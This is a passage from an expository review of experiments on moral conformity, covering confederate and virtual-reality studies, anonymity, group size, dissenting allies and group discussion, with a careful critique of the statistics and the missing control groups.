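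Neither experiment shows whether video weakens the pressure. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues give several reasons why it might, such as the lack of real eye contact and people's habit of looking at themselves. To find out, someone would have to assign people at random to a video call or a room and ask them the same questions.

### Contradicting people's own verdicts

The experiments described so far compare different people. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, instead compared people with themselves, and asked about someone's character rather than an action. In their first study, 103 students in Poland, 92 of them women, used a website at home to read 20 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, a head cheerleader booing her own school's team, and a man talking loudly on his phone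 in a cinema. For each description, the students chose whether the person was "mainly a good person" or "mainly a bad person".

About two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory and found three other people waiting. The experimenter said she was running late and asked whether she could test all four together. She then took answers in order, starting with the person farthest from the door. The student had been given the chair nearest the door and so answered last. The other three were confederates. The experimenters had told them what the student had answered at home, and they gave the opposite answer on all 20 descriptions.

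This is in some ways a harsher test than Asch's, because the group contradicted the participant's recorded opinion every time. Asch's confederates gave the correct answer on six of the 18 trials, and the confederates in the Zoom study occasionally disagreed among themselves. But Bocian and colleagues chose behaviour that people in earlier research had rated as moderately wrong, so most participants probably did not hold very firm opinions about it.

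On average, participants reversed 43% of their earlier verdicts, but the figure varied widely between descriptions. Sixty of the 103 changed their minds about the man in the cinema, and only seven did about another breach of social norms. Participants also differed from one another, though not in the way people do on the line task. The standard deviation of their individual rates was 20 percentage points. If everyone had had the same 43% chance of switching on each description, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points, so some people were more prone to switch than others. If some participants had always switched and the rest never had, the standard deviation would have been about 50 points. Most participants must therefore have gone along with the group on some descriptions and resisted it on others.

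Participants reported little influence from the group. Afterwards they rated five statements, including "I felt confident about my answers" and a reverse-scored statement that the others' answers had affected their own. The average was 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means complete confidence. Yet they had just reversed more than two fifths of their verdicts. They may have been persuaded, failed to notice the influence, or preferred not to admit it.

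Bocian and colleagues write that groups changed people's private judgments, but the second set of answers was public. They would have needed to ask again in private, after the confederates had left, to know whether anyone still held the new opinion. Their results don't distinguish participants who were convinced from those who said "mainly a bad person" to avoid an awkward moment.

### The same verdicts in virtual reality

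The second study replaced the room with a virtual one. The participants were 138 students at a British university, again mostly women. After answering the same questions at home, each came to the laboratory alone, put on a headset and sat at a virtual table with three avatars. The avatars did not speak and moved only to turn their heads now and then. When a virtual research assistant asked for their verdicts, the word "good" or "bad" appeared for each avatar on a whiteboard. The participant answered last, by pressing a button on a game controller.

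Seventy participants believed that the avatars belonged to three other students wearing headsets in separate rooms. The experimenters told the other 68 that the avatars were controlled by three new algorithms the university's engineering school was testing. In fact the software behaved identically in both conditions and, as before, always contradicted the participant's earlier answer. Participants reversed 30% of their verdicts when they thought the avatars were people and 26% when they thought they were AI.

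### How much of the switching did the group cause?

These percentages are raw change rates, although Bocian and colleagues treat them as rates of conformity. No control group judged the same people twice without hearing anyone else. Lisciandra and colleagues had already included such a control in a similar experiment in 2013, as Alshaalan describes, by having some participants rate the same cases again alone.

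Bocian and colleagues admit that some judgments might have changed naturally, but they give two reasons why this is not a major concern. Earlier research, including work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, had found moral judgments generally stable over six to eight days, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. They also expect a choice between two options to vary less than a rating on a scale, because people are more likely to remember what they chose.

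Neither reason is very reassuring. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66, but the same paper reported a reversal rate of 14%, and the rate is probably closer to 20% for questions without a neutral option. Two weeks also gives people more time to change their minds than one week does. Participants might have remembered their answers after ten minutes, but probably few could recall 20 verdicts about strangers after two weeks. The choice of moderately wrong behaviour will also have increased reversals, since people contradict themselves most on close calls.

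With a retest reversal rate of 14%, the corrected rate for the room is (0.43 − 0.14) / 0.86, or about 34%. The table shows the same calculation for the other conditions and for two higher reversal rates.

| Who contradicted the participant | Raw change rate | Corrected, *b* = 14% | Corrected, *b* = 20% | Corrected, *b* = 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people in a room | 43% | 34% | 29% | 23% |
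| Avatars supposedly run by people | 30% | 19% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Avatars supposedly run by AI | 26% | 14% | 7.5% | 0% |

The column for 26% shows the extreme case, in which the AI avatars had no influence and every switch in that condition was ordinary inconsistency. That much inconsistency is conceivable, because people's answers to the divisive choices in the kidney studies implied reversal rates of 21% to 24% with nobody pressing them. Even in that case, the people in the room changed 23% of the verdicts that would otherwise have stayed the same, provided that the Polish students were no more inconsistent than the British ones. The influence of a live group is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the avatars' influence depends on how often people would have switched without any pressure, which nobody measured.

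The ordinary reversal rate could also have been lower than 14%, and on some descriptions it certainly was. On one description, only seven of 103 people switched in the room. The ordinary rate there can't have been much above 7%, because a group that contradicts people is unlikely to make them more consistent. But that description was a clear case, and the researchers had picked most of the 20 descriptions for being unclear, so its rate can't represent the whole set.

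In one respect the correction suits this experiment unusually well, because the group was unlikely to stop people who would have switched on their own. The three confederates opposed the answer the participant had given two weeks earlier, whatever the participant now thought. Participants who had changed their minds in the meantime therefore found that the confederates agreed with them, and had no reason to change back.

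The lack of a control group also makes it hard to interpret the differences between kinds of wrongdoing. In the room, participants reversed 32% of their verdicts on people who had hurt someone, compared with 46% to 52% for unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and offences against purity. Bocian and colleagues conclude that people conform less when harm is involved. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if people were equally easy to influence in every area and had steadier opinions about harm.

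### What McNemar's test can detect

For each description, Bocian and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two answers from the same people, to check whether the changes were more than chance. The test leaves out everyone who gave the same answer twice and compares how many of the rest moved in each direction, so it doesn't measure how many people changed. The result is significant if 30 people switch from good to bad and ten switch from bad to good, but not if 30 switch each way, even though more people have switched in the second case.

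The *p*-values can be badly misleading about how many people changed their verdicts. In the room, 56 of the 103 participants reversed their verdict on the cheerleader, one of the highest figures in the study, but the test gave *p* = .894, which fits 29 switches one way and 27 the other. In the condition with AI avatars, only 12 of 68 people reversed their verdict on one of the social-norm cases, and the test gave *p* < .001, which requires all 12 to have switched in the same direction. A reader who relied on the *p*-values would think that the group had no effect on verdicts about the cheerleader and a powerful effect in the other case.

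In most experiments a group pushes everyone in the same direction, and McNemar's test would then work well. Here the confederates pushed those who had said "good" towards "bad" and those who had said "bad" towards "good". If participants start out evenly divided and the group is equally persuasive to both sides, the switches cancel out, however many there are. So when Bocian and colleagues write that participants changed their judgments on 15 of the 20 descriptions in the room, this is the number on which the changes were lopsided. (Their table actually shows 14 below the usual threshold of .05.)

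The test still partly makes up for the missing control group. If people are merely inconsistent, about as many should switch from good to bad as from bad to good, leaving the totals roughly unchanged. A group that contradicts everyone can shift the totals. If 80 people say "good" and 20 say "bad", and the group persuades 40% of each, then 32 switch one way and only eight the other. Fourteen lopsided results out of 20 are more than inconsistency should produce, and so are the 13 for the avatars supposedly run by people and the 12 for those supposedly run by AI. This is evidence that even the AI avatars had some influence, and that 26% is too high a value for *b*.

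The lopsided changes could have another cause. Participants first answered in private at home and then in front of an experimenter, real or virtual. Being watched could have made them harsher or more forgiving about some behaviour, regardless of what the group said. A control group answering in the same place would have shown whether it did.

### People, avatars and AI

The share of verdicts that participants reversed was 13 percentage points lower with avatars supposedly run by people than with real people in the room, and 17 points lower with AI avatars. Bocian and colleagues explain this with a theory that others influence us more the more real and human they seem. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign participants to the room or the headset. The students in the room were Polish, those with headsets were British, and conformity on the line task varies between countries. The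 students in the room also had to say their verdict aloud to three strangers, while those with headsets pressed a button. Bocian and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

The comparison between the two kinds of avatar is cleaner, because only the cover story differed. The gap was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point in favour of the AI to 9 points in favour of the humans. Bocian and colleagues conclude that who controlled the avatars made no difference. They count this as confirming their second hypothesis, but the paper's introduction gives that hypothesis as a prediction that people would conform more to avatars run by humans. The gap between the raw rates, 30% for the supposedly human avatars and 26% for the AI ones, is proportionally larger after correction. If *b* is 20%, the supposedly human avatars changed 12.5%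 of the stable verdicts and the AI avatars 7.5%, which is three fifths as many. The data are too thin to show whether people follow AI less than humans or equally.

Bocian and colleagues describe two other virtual reality experiments in which participants went along with avatars to about the same extent whether they believed that people or computers controlled them. One used Asch's line task, with five avatars giving wrong answers. In the other, participants placed bets at a virtual blackjack table.

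Bocian and colleagues think participants relied on the AI avatars' opinions of the cheerleader mainly for information. People might want the approval of other students but would hardly want that of software, so participants who followed the avatars presumably thought the avatars had judged the case better. This argument does not easily explain the line experiment, where participants also conformed to computers even though the right answer was in plain view and they had little need of information. People may respond socially to anything that sits at a table and turns its head, whatever they have been told about it. Participants may also have cared what the experimenter thought, since the experimenter was human and would see their answers in every condition.

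## Anonymity: counts on a screen, comment threads and being watched

Researchers use "anonymity", which one might expect to reduce conformity, for at least three situations. The other people may be out of sight, so that a participant reads their answers instead of hearing them. The participant's own answer may be hidden from the others. Or nobody may be identifiable, because everyone appears under a username or only as part of a total. *Quantifying the Effect of Social Presence on Online Social Conformity* (Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats the visibility of responses and the way users are represented as separate factors.

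| Setting | Others out of sight | Own answer hidden from them | Nobody identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in turn in a room | No | No | No |
| Answering on computers in the same room | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Commenting under a username | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filling in an online survey alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main motive for normative influence disappears only when the answer is hidden, since a group can't approve or disapprove of an answer it never sees. Informational influence doesn't depend on an audience, so it can operate in all four settings.

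### Spoken answers and answers on a screen

*Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) compared a group that spoke its answers with one that entered them on computers. Lisciandra's doctoral thesis, *The Emergence of Norms in Society* (2013), gives the results in detail. Ninety-seven Dutch-speaking students read 30 short stories about someone breaking a norm and rated each from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 7 (strongly approve). Ten stories involved moral norms, which forbid harm or injustice regardless of local custom (a designated driver gets drunk). Ten involved social norms, which depend on what people expect of one another (a man lets his friends buy him drinks, then buys one only for himself). The last ten involved what the researchers call decency norms (a woman eats cereal with insects in it).

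Everyone first answered alone online. Two weeks later the experimenters told participants that a server error had lost their answers. Thirty-three students then answered again aloud, sitting with three confederates. Another 35 sat in the same room as the confederates but couldn't see their faces, and everyone in the room gave their ratings through a computer. The remaining 29, the control group, repeated the online questionnaire.

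The confederates agreed with one another on all 30 stories. Their answer was two points away from the average first rating, in the direction that fewer people had favoured. If *O* is the confederates' answer, *M*₁ the participant's first rating and *M*₂ the second, the conformity score is

*C* = |*O* − *M*₁| − |*O* − *M*₂|

A student who moves from 2 to 3 when the group says 4 scores 1, and one who moves away from the group gets a negative score. The first three columns of figures below show median scores. The last two, calculated from the thesis's test statistics, show the chance that a randomly chosen student from the group condition moved further towards the confederates than a randomly chosen student from the control. If the group had no influence, that chance would be 50%.

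| Norm | Aloud | On screen | No group | Aloud against no group | On screen against no group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 69% | 61% |
| Social | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 91% | 71% |
| Decency | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 81% | about 50% |
| All | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 88% | 68% |

Computers weakened the group's influence without removing it. Over all 30 stories, the students who answered on a screen still conformed significantly more than the control group (*p* = .01). They did so clearly on social norms and apparently not at all on decency norms. On moral norms the result was not significant (*p* = .13), but with about 30 students in each condition that is poor evidence of no effect. The gap between 69% and 61% is small enough to be chance, so the experiment can't show that people conform on moral questions aloud but not on a screen. (Accounts of this result vary. A poster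 by Alshaalan, Hanoch and Gummerum has the on-screen students conforming on moral and decency norms and less on social ones, which is nearly the reverse of what the thesis reports.)

Even when answers were given aloud, the median shift in moral ratings was only 0.40 points, at most about a fifth of the distance to the confederates' ratings, which were on average at least two points away. Ignoring direction, moral ratings changed by an average of 0.63 points in the control group (no confederates), 0.78 on a screen and 0.81 aloud. Most of the change would therefore have happened without a group, although it would not have tended towards the confederates' ratings.

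Normative influence could explain some of the drop from speech to screen, if it's easier to defy people whose faces you can't see. But the screen also removed information. Someone who hears three people condemn an act without hesitating learns that they seem sure of it, and a number on a monitor doesn't convey that. The screen condition also wasn't private, because the students knew the others were in the room and had every reason to think the others would see their ratings.

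Alshaalan and colleagues had 50 British and 164 Kuwaiti adults interact by computer with three anonymous group members, who rated dubious actions as more permissible than the participants had. On the same conformity score, the British participants moved about 0.2 points on moral violations, much like the Dutch students at their screens. However, the poster mentions no control group, which matters a lot here because a person who strongly disapproves of stealing is already at the end of the scale. If they answer differently the second time, they can only move towards the more permissive group, and the score counts this as conformity.

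### A bare count of strangers

A count of other people's answers can influence people even when there is no group to interact with. Alshaalan and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Kelly and colleagues gave participants only statistics about how others had answered. The participants were American users of a website that pays people for small tasks. Of these, 302 read about a family who eat their dead pet dog, and another 290 read about passengers on a sinking lifeboat who sacrifice an overweight, injured man or woman to save the rest. Both groups rated the act they read about from 0 (completely morally acceptable) to 10 (completely morally condemnable).

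Before rating the dog story, some participants read that 58 previous survey takers had rated it as condemnable. Others read that 58 had rated it as acceptable, and a baseline group read no count. The number was 65 for the lifeboat. The table gives the average ratings, and *d* is the difference between the average ratings of the two groups that read a count, in standard deviations.

| Story | Count said "acceptable" | No count | Count said "condemnable" | *d* |
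|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5.80 | 6.26 | 7.09 | 0.39 |
| Lifeboat | 4.82 | 5.43 | 6.08 | 0.42 |

In both stories, ratings differed significantly between the two counts, but neither count differed significantly from the baseline. Because people were randomly assigned to conditions, the gap between the counts is good evidence that they affected ratings. The gap is about 1.3 points, so if each count accounts for half of it, each moved ratings by about 0.65. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts about twice that size, so it could have missed shifts of 0.65 from the baseline.

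The baseline comparisons therefore don't show that a count has no effect by itself. They leave open whether the "condemnable" count made people harsher, the "acceptable" count made them more lenient, or both. In each story, the baseline fell between the judgments made under the two counts, as it would if both counts had an effect, but with this much noise it could easily have been there by chance.

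The *d* of about 0.4 is also the distance between people pushed in opposite directions, like the 38-point gap on political questions in the Swiss experiment. It has to be halved before it can be compared with experiments in which a group pushes one way. Seeing one count therefore moved the average participant by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. Because the results are average ratings, we can't tell from them how many people crossed from "acceptable" to "condemnable".

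Still, it's surprising that the counts had any effect. Participants didn't know how many people had answered, so they couldn't tell whether "58 people" was a majority. The counts were also genuine, so some earlier respondents had taken each side, but each participant learned about only one.

### Pie charts and personality

In the first stage of *Personality factors of moral conformity in solving moral dilemmas* (Badiev, 2025), 223 Russian students judged whether the actions in a series of dilemmas were permissible. In the second, 66 students judged the same dilemmas, some of them after seeing pie charts that supposedly showed the earlier answers. The charts falsely showed a majority for "impermissible" when most people had said "permissible", and vice versa.

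The second stage used a Solomon four-group design, with two experimental and two control groups. In this design, some participants have answered before and others haven't, so the researcher can check whether an earlier answer changes how people respond to pressure. The design is excellent for this problem but needs far more people than Badiev had. The study involved 242 students in all, so only 19 of the 66 can have been new, and he had to divide them between two groups.

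Badiev found conformity towards both utilitarian and deontological majorities. Some people also moved away from the majority, which he calls counterconforming, but only when the majority was deontological. The samples were small, so this asymmetry may well be due to chance. Counterconformity still matters for measurement, because an average shift can hide people moving in opposite directions.

In *Moral Conformity and Individual Traits*, Fedorov (2025) tested a larger sample of 252 people, whose average age was about 20. Fedorov compared answers from the same person and again found conformity in both directions, with no difference between the two directions or between men and women. Cluster analysis, which groups people by how similar their responses are, produced four groups. Thirty-four per cent of participants conformed markedly in at least one direction.

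The 34% figure is close to Asch's third only by coincidence, because it is a share of people and Asch's is a share of answers. It also depends on what counts as "marked" and on where the clustering method set the boundaries between groups. Most clustering methods will divide people into groups even if they vary smoothly from stubborn to compliant. The other 66% may include many who changed an answer or two.

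Fedorov also gave participants questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality factors (such as extraversion and agreeableness), the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, their ethical outlook, and social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. None was related to conformity, and Badiev found no link to personality or ethical outlook either. Both conclude that moral conformity is universal, but a missing correlation is weak evidence for that. A few dilemmas give only a rough measure of how conformist someone is, especially when people reverse some of their verdicts unprompted, and a rough measure correlates weakly with everything. The result for social desirability still suggests that people don't conform mainly to make a good impression, since those who care most about impressions should then have conformed more.

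### Comment threads

Experimenters choose what participants see and make sure they answer, whereas people on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole judge strangers of their own accord. A poster describes a quarrel and asks whether they behaved badly. Commenters, known only by their usernames, can give one of four verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the poster isn't, everyone is, or nobody is. Readers vote for the comments they agree with. Eighteen hours after the post, the software adds up the votes and displays the winning verdict beside the title, so nearly everyone who arrives later sees it.

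Goglia, Vega and Gandelli analysed 4,695 of these threads, containing about four million comments, in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026). They reasoned that if people conform, disagreement should fall once the verdict is on display. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of comments giving each verdict, and rescaled it to run from 0 if everyone agrees to 1 if the verdicts are evenly spread. On average, disagreement stayed stable after the eighteenth hour.

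They interpret their results as anti-conformity. They say later commenters kept to the majority's general side, favourable or unfavourable, but diverged from its exact verdict. For example, when the official verdict is that the post's author did nothing wrong, a later commenter might reply that nobody did anything wrong. The comments' language also became more persuasive.

The stable entropy is weak evidence against conformity, because Goglia and colleagues recalculated it over the whole thread each time someone commented. If 400 people have split 70–30 between two verdicts and the next 40 all side with the majority, the entropy falls only from 0.88 to 0.85. People who commented before the eighteenth hour were also exposed to influence, since they could already read the other comments.

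There is better evidence that comments change when the verdict appears. In a sample of 800 threads, the mix of verdicts in the first 50 comments after the eighteenth hour differed significantly from the mix in the last 50 before it, while the two preceding sets of 50 did not differ from each other. The largest change was an increase in comments that gave no verdict. In a separate analysis of the 12 hours on either side, the jumps at the eighteenth hour were statistically significant but small.

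A simpler explanation than anti-conformity is that verdicts posted after 18 hours are not counted, so commenters have less reason to include one. People who agree with the displayed verdict may also be less likely to comment than people who disagree, because they feel there is nothing left to say. In that case the comments would move away from the majority even if nobody changed their mind.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because only 1% of users gave a verdict again after the announcement. The study compares early commenters with different people who came later, so it can't show how often individuals change their minds. It also doesn't contradict the survey experiments, where everyone had to answer even if they had nothing to add.

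### Being watched by someone with no opinion

If wanting to look good affects people's moral judgments, being watched might change those judgments even when the observer expresses no view. This may have happened in the experiments on judgments of character, where participants answered first at home and then with other people present.

Lee, Sul and Kim (2018), in *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned people to answer trolley-type dilemmas with or without an observer. They expected reputation to matter because deontological and utilitarian answers can give opposite impressions of a person. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge may seem more trustworthy than someone willing to do it, even if pushing him would save more lives. Observed participants gave more deontological judgments.

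The finding has not held up so far. FORRT's *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, an entry in the same atlas that covers Asch's experiment, records one replication, by Szumowska and colleagues in 2026, and marks it as failed. The quoted result is for an interaction, which tests whether observation affected some kinds of dilemma more than others. It was far from significant (*p* = .768), with an effect size of 0.002, or about 0.2% of the relevant variation. The test's degrees of freedom imply roughly 156 participants, if there were two groups. With a sample of that size, the result makes a large interaction unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. It also doesn't show whether observed people were more deontological overall.

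*You can't judge me!*, a study of virtual environments, also found that virtual observers did not influence moral judgments. Silent observers may still matter to children. *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, by Lee and Song, found that 3-year-olds' conformity depended on whether the observers could hear what the children said. But that result concerns how an audience affects conformity to other people's opinions. For adults, there is now little evidence that an audience expressing no opinion pushes moral judgments in a particular direction.

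### Influence without an audience

Informational influence is the kind of social influence most likely to persist when nobody can see a person's answer. The online participants who read about the dog and the lifeboat had no group to please and no prospect of meeting the 58 or 65 strangers, but the counts still affected their ratings.

People also seem to treat what others do as evidence of what is right, even when no one has expressed a view. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a behaviour before and after telling them that either 20% or 80% of others engaged in it. Participants judged the behaviour more moral after learning that it was common. They were told only how others behaved and nothing about how others judged the behaviour, so this isn't moral conformity in the strict sense.

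*Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons* (Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2020) also emphasises epistemic concerns (the wish to get the answer right) over purely social ones, but argues that moral conformity probably still leads to unreliable judgments. The bare counts are a good example. Taking other people's views into account can be sensible, but a total with no denominator is almost no evidence of what most people think, let alone of whether they are right.

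The evidence for informational influence isn't conclusive. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and tried to please them, even with no group involved. Some people may also want to be the sort of person who agrees with others, whether or not anyone finds out. How much normative influence an audience adds is even less clear. Lisciandra's students conformed less when they answered on screens instead of aloud, but the switch removed the others' voices and faces and probably left the students' own answers visible. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same answers on the same screen and vary only whether the group would see the participant's reply. Any extra conformity when replies were visible would be normative, and the conformity that remained when they were hidden, after subtracting ordinary reversals, would be mostly informational.

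## Group size, a dissenting ally and discussion

The moral experiments used groups of three or four confederates, who nearly always agreed with one another, whereas a user who objects to a model's verdict is usually alone. To compare the two situations, we need to know how much conformity depends on the number of people who disagree with the participant. Most of the evidence on that comes from experiments about lines, dots and colours.

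### How many opponents it takes

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) varied the number of confederates from one to 15. A single opponent had little effect, and participants got only 3.6% of the critical comparisons wrong. Errors rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but barely changed with larger groups. Asch thought the group only had to be large enough to look representative. Once three people agree, the participant has no reason to expect a fourth to take his side, so a fourth opponent tells him little.

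Asch's experiments show that one opponent had much less influence than three, but exactly how influence changed with group size is doubtful. Textbooks often treat the question as settled. Adetula and colleagues, for example, write that the effect of group size stops increasing after three or four people. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, is less sure, partly because Asch's reports contradict one another. The largest group has 16 members in a 1951 paper, but 10 to 15 in a reprint a year later. The 1951 paper has results for eight opponents, while the 1955 article has none for eight but gives some for seven and nine.

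Later researchers proposed formulas for it. In each of the three below, *N* is the number of opponents and *I* is their influence, measured here as the percentage of answers they change. In Latané's social impact theory, every extra opponent adds something, but less than the one before:

*I* = *s* × *N*^*t*, with *t* less than 1

Tanford and Penrod's social influence model is S-shaped. The second opponent adds more than the first, and influence soon levels off at a ceiling, *m*:

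*I* = *m* × exp(−4 × exp(−*N*^1.175))

Mullen uses the opponents' share of the whole group. He thinks that people who are heavily outnumbered become more self-conscious and so try harder to meet the group's standard:

*I* = *a* × *N* / (*N* + 1)

The table compares these with Asch's figures. Bond chose the constants (*s* = 20%, *t* = 0.46, *m* = 33%, *a* = 44%) to make the curves nearly agree at three opponents.

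| Opponents | Asch's error rate | Latané | Tanford and Penrod | Mullen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 20% | 8% | 22% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 28% | 22% | 29% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 38% | 32% | 35% |
| 7 | 37.1% | 49% | 33% | 39% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 70% | 33% | 41% |

In Latané's formula, the second opponent adds 7.5 percentage points to the share of answers that people change, and the fourth adds 4.7. The predicted share has no upper limit and, with these constants, exceeds 100% at 34 opponents. The formula therefore fails for groups that large, though it might still describe small groups well.

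The three curves differ most for a single opponent and for crowds, the sizes researchers have studied least. Bond pooled 125 experiments that used Asch's line task. Only four had a single opponent, and only one, by Asch, had more than nine. Among the experiments with at least two opponents, a straight line fitted about as well as any of the curves.

### Public and private answers

Bond also found that the effect of extra opponents depended on whether the group would learn the participant's answer. In some experiments everyone sat in the same room, and in others participants sat in separate booths and saw false reports of the others' answers. The last column of the table below shows how much each extra opponent added to the conformity effect, which averaged about 0.9 standard deviations across all the experiments.

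| Setting | Participant's answer | Experiments | Added by each extra opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | Known to the group | 79 | 0.06 |
| Same room | Hidden | 4 | −0.14 |
| Booths | Known to the group | 28 | 0.03 |
| Booths | Hidden | 10 | 0.09 |

Bond suggests that when the group will know a person's answer, a small majority may already exert nearly all the pressure to fit in. Private answers depend more on informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, and a larger group provides more evidence. This would explain why group size mattered most in the booths where answers were hidden. The negative figure comes from only four experiments. Bond offers two possible explanations for it: a large unanimous group makes people suspicious, or people rebel against strong pressure when nobody can see them do it.

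These comparisons are between experiments that may have differed in other ways, and the result of at least one direct test conflicts with them. According to Bond, Insko and colleagues had 203 women judge colours while either one or four people opposed them. The number of opponents made more difference when answers were public, and also when participants believed that the correct answer could be verified. If the same is true of moral questions, the number of opponents should matter less to people who think such questions have no verifiable answer.

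Bond found only 16 experiments that varied the size of a unanimous majority. In four of these, participants gave opinions, and the two largest had conflicting results. Latané and Davis tested 1,008 students with up to 12 opponents and found that influence kept growing, but more and more slowly. Stang tested 300 students and found that four opponents had more influence than none, but that eight or 12 had no more influence than four. In both experiments the participants answered privately and the majority was absent, so the setting doesn't obviously explain the difference.

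The number of people may also matter less than the number of independent opinions. In an experiment by Wilder that Bond cites, people described as members of a discussion group had less influence than the same number described as unconnected individuals, even though the group members had supposedly formed their opinions before any discussion.

### One ally

A single dissenter can undo most of the majority's influence. When Asch gave participants a partner who answered correctly, they made a quarter as many errors as against a unanimous group. That would mean about 9% of answers were wrong, although Adetula and colleagues give the figure as 5%. Participants felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

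In another variation, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. While he was answering correctly, 18 of the 27 participants made no errors. After he switched, errors rose to about the level of people who had faced a unanimous group throughout. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Resisting the group earlier evidently didn't make people independent, but an ally who left without changing his mind still gave them some support.

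Asch used dissenters who were also wrong to test whether a partner helps because he is right or merely because he breaks the group's unanimity. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the correct length, errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate ones like the dissenter's. When the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority, errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. So a dissenter can greatly reduce errors in judging lines even when he is wrong too.

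In the late 1960s, Allen and Levine also found that conformity falls when the dissenter is even more wrong than the majority, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. A Macmillan textbook adds that a dissenter whose competence is in doubt can reduce conformity, and gives the example of one who wore thick glasses.

The kind of dissenter seems to matter more for opinions than for visual judgments. In an experiment reported in *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence*, female students answered visual and opinion questions under group pressure. A dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both kinds of question, while one more extreme than the majority reduced it significantly only on the visual questions. These results matched earlier data, but the paper questions whether Allen and Levine's explanation of why dissenters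 reduce conformity on visual questions holds generally.

One possible reason for the difference is that people expect opinions to vary. A disagreement about the length of a line makes the whole group look less reliable, because it shows that somebody can't see properly, but a disagreement about politics doesn't. Suppose you think a lie was slightly wrong and four people call it acceptable. If moral questions work like other opinions, a fifth person would help you keep your view by also calling the lie wrong, but not by calling it admirable. When the only possible answers are yes and no, the second kind of dissent can't occur, because anyone who disagrees with the majority must agree with you.

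### What the moral experiments leave out

None of the moral experiments described so far set out to test the effect of group size or of an ally. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues did not vary the number of confederates on their Zoom calls, and they say they can't tell whether a larger group would have produced more conformity. Comparing their four confederates with the three in other experiments wouldn't help, because the dilemmas, countries and ways of answering also differed. Deutchman and colleagues did vary a percentage, but it described what people did, not what they thought was right.

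The filler dilemmas in the Zoom study come closest to testing unanimity. In one, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building, and two of the four confederates called this appropriate. Only 3% of participants in the group agreed, compared with 5% of those who answered alone. When all four confederates approved of killing a healthy patient for his organs, 15% of participants agreed. We would expect this difference if people need only a little support to resist a shocking opinion. But the dilemmas were different, and a two-to-two split has no majority, so the comparison is only suggestive.

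Outside the laboratory, people often keep their moral and political views despite knowing that huge numbers of others disagree. *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, by Oktar and Lombrozo, reports two experiments with about 350 people each, in which roughly 85% did not question their views on controversial issues even though they knew others disagreed. This doesn't show that the number of opponents has no effect, because anyone with an opinion on a controversial issue also has a great many allies.

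### Talking it over

In Asch-type experiments, group members state their answers without giving reasons. Real groups usually discuss moral questions, and *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) reports two experiments on what happens when they do. The first, which Keshmirian's thesis describes in detail, involved 73 people in 16 groups of four or five, all of them real participants. It used 16 stories in which someone broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Half were sacrificial dilemmas, and the rest were closer to everyday life. In one of the everyday stories, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

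Participants first privately rated how acceptable the decision in each of 16 stories was, from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the stories, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each, and everyone privately rated all 16 again. The groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the private ones, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.4 times as great. On average, the second private ratings did not differ from the first, whether or not the group had discussed the story.

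This isn't conformity of the kind Asch measured. Instead of answering individually against a scripted majority, Keshmirian's participants exchanged reasons and had to produce one joint answer, which some of them may have accepted as a compromise. Conformity also has no direction of its own, because it takes people wherever the majority happens to be. These groups moved in a utilitarian direction compared with their own members' private ratings. (Groups of language models also become more utilitarian, though by a different mechanism, according to Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*.)

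Normative influence probably still had some effect. The thesis concludes that people consented to verdicts they did not necessarily believe, since their average private ratings returned to their initial level. That is plausible, but the average would also stay the same if discussion drew a harsh member and a lenient member towards each other. People also gave their second private ratings in the same session, when they could still remember their first.

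The reason for the utilitarian shift is also uncertain. If good arguments had persuaded people, the shift should have lasted into the second private ratings, but it did not. Keshmirian and colleagues think that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. In their second experiment, held online, anxiety fell during and after the discussion. However, this explanation was not among the hypotheses they registered before the first experiment. In addition, every decision in the first experiment was utilitarian, so groups that were simply more forgiving would have produced the same ratings.

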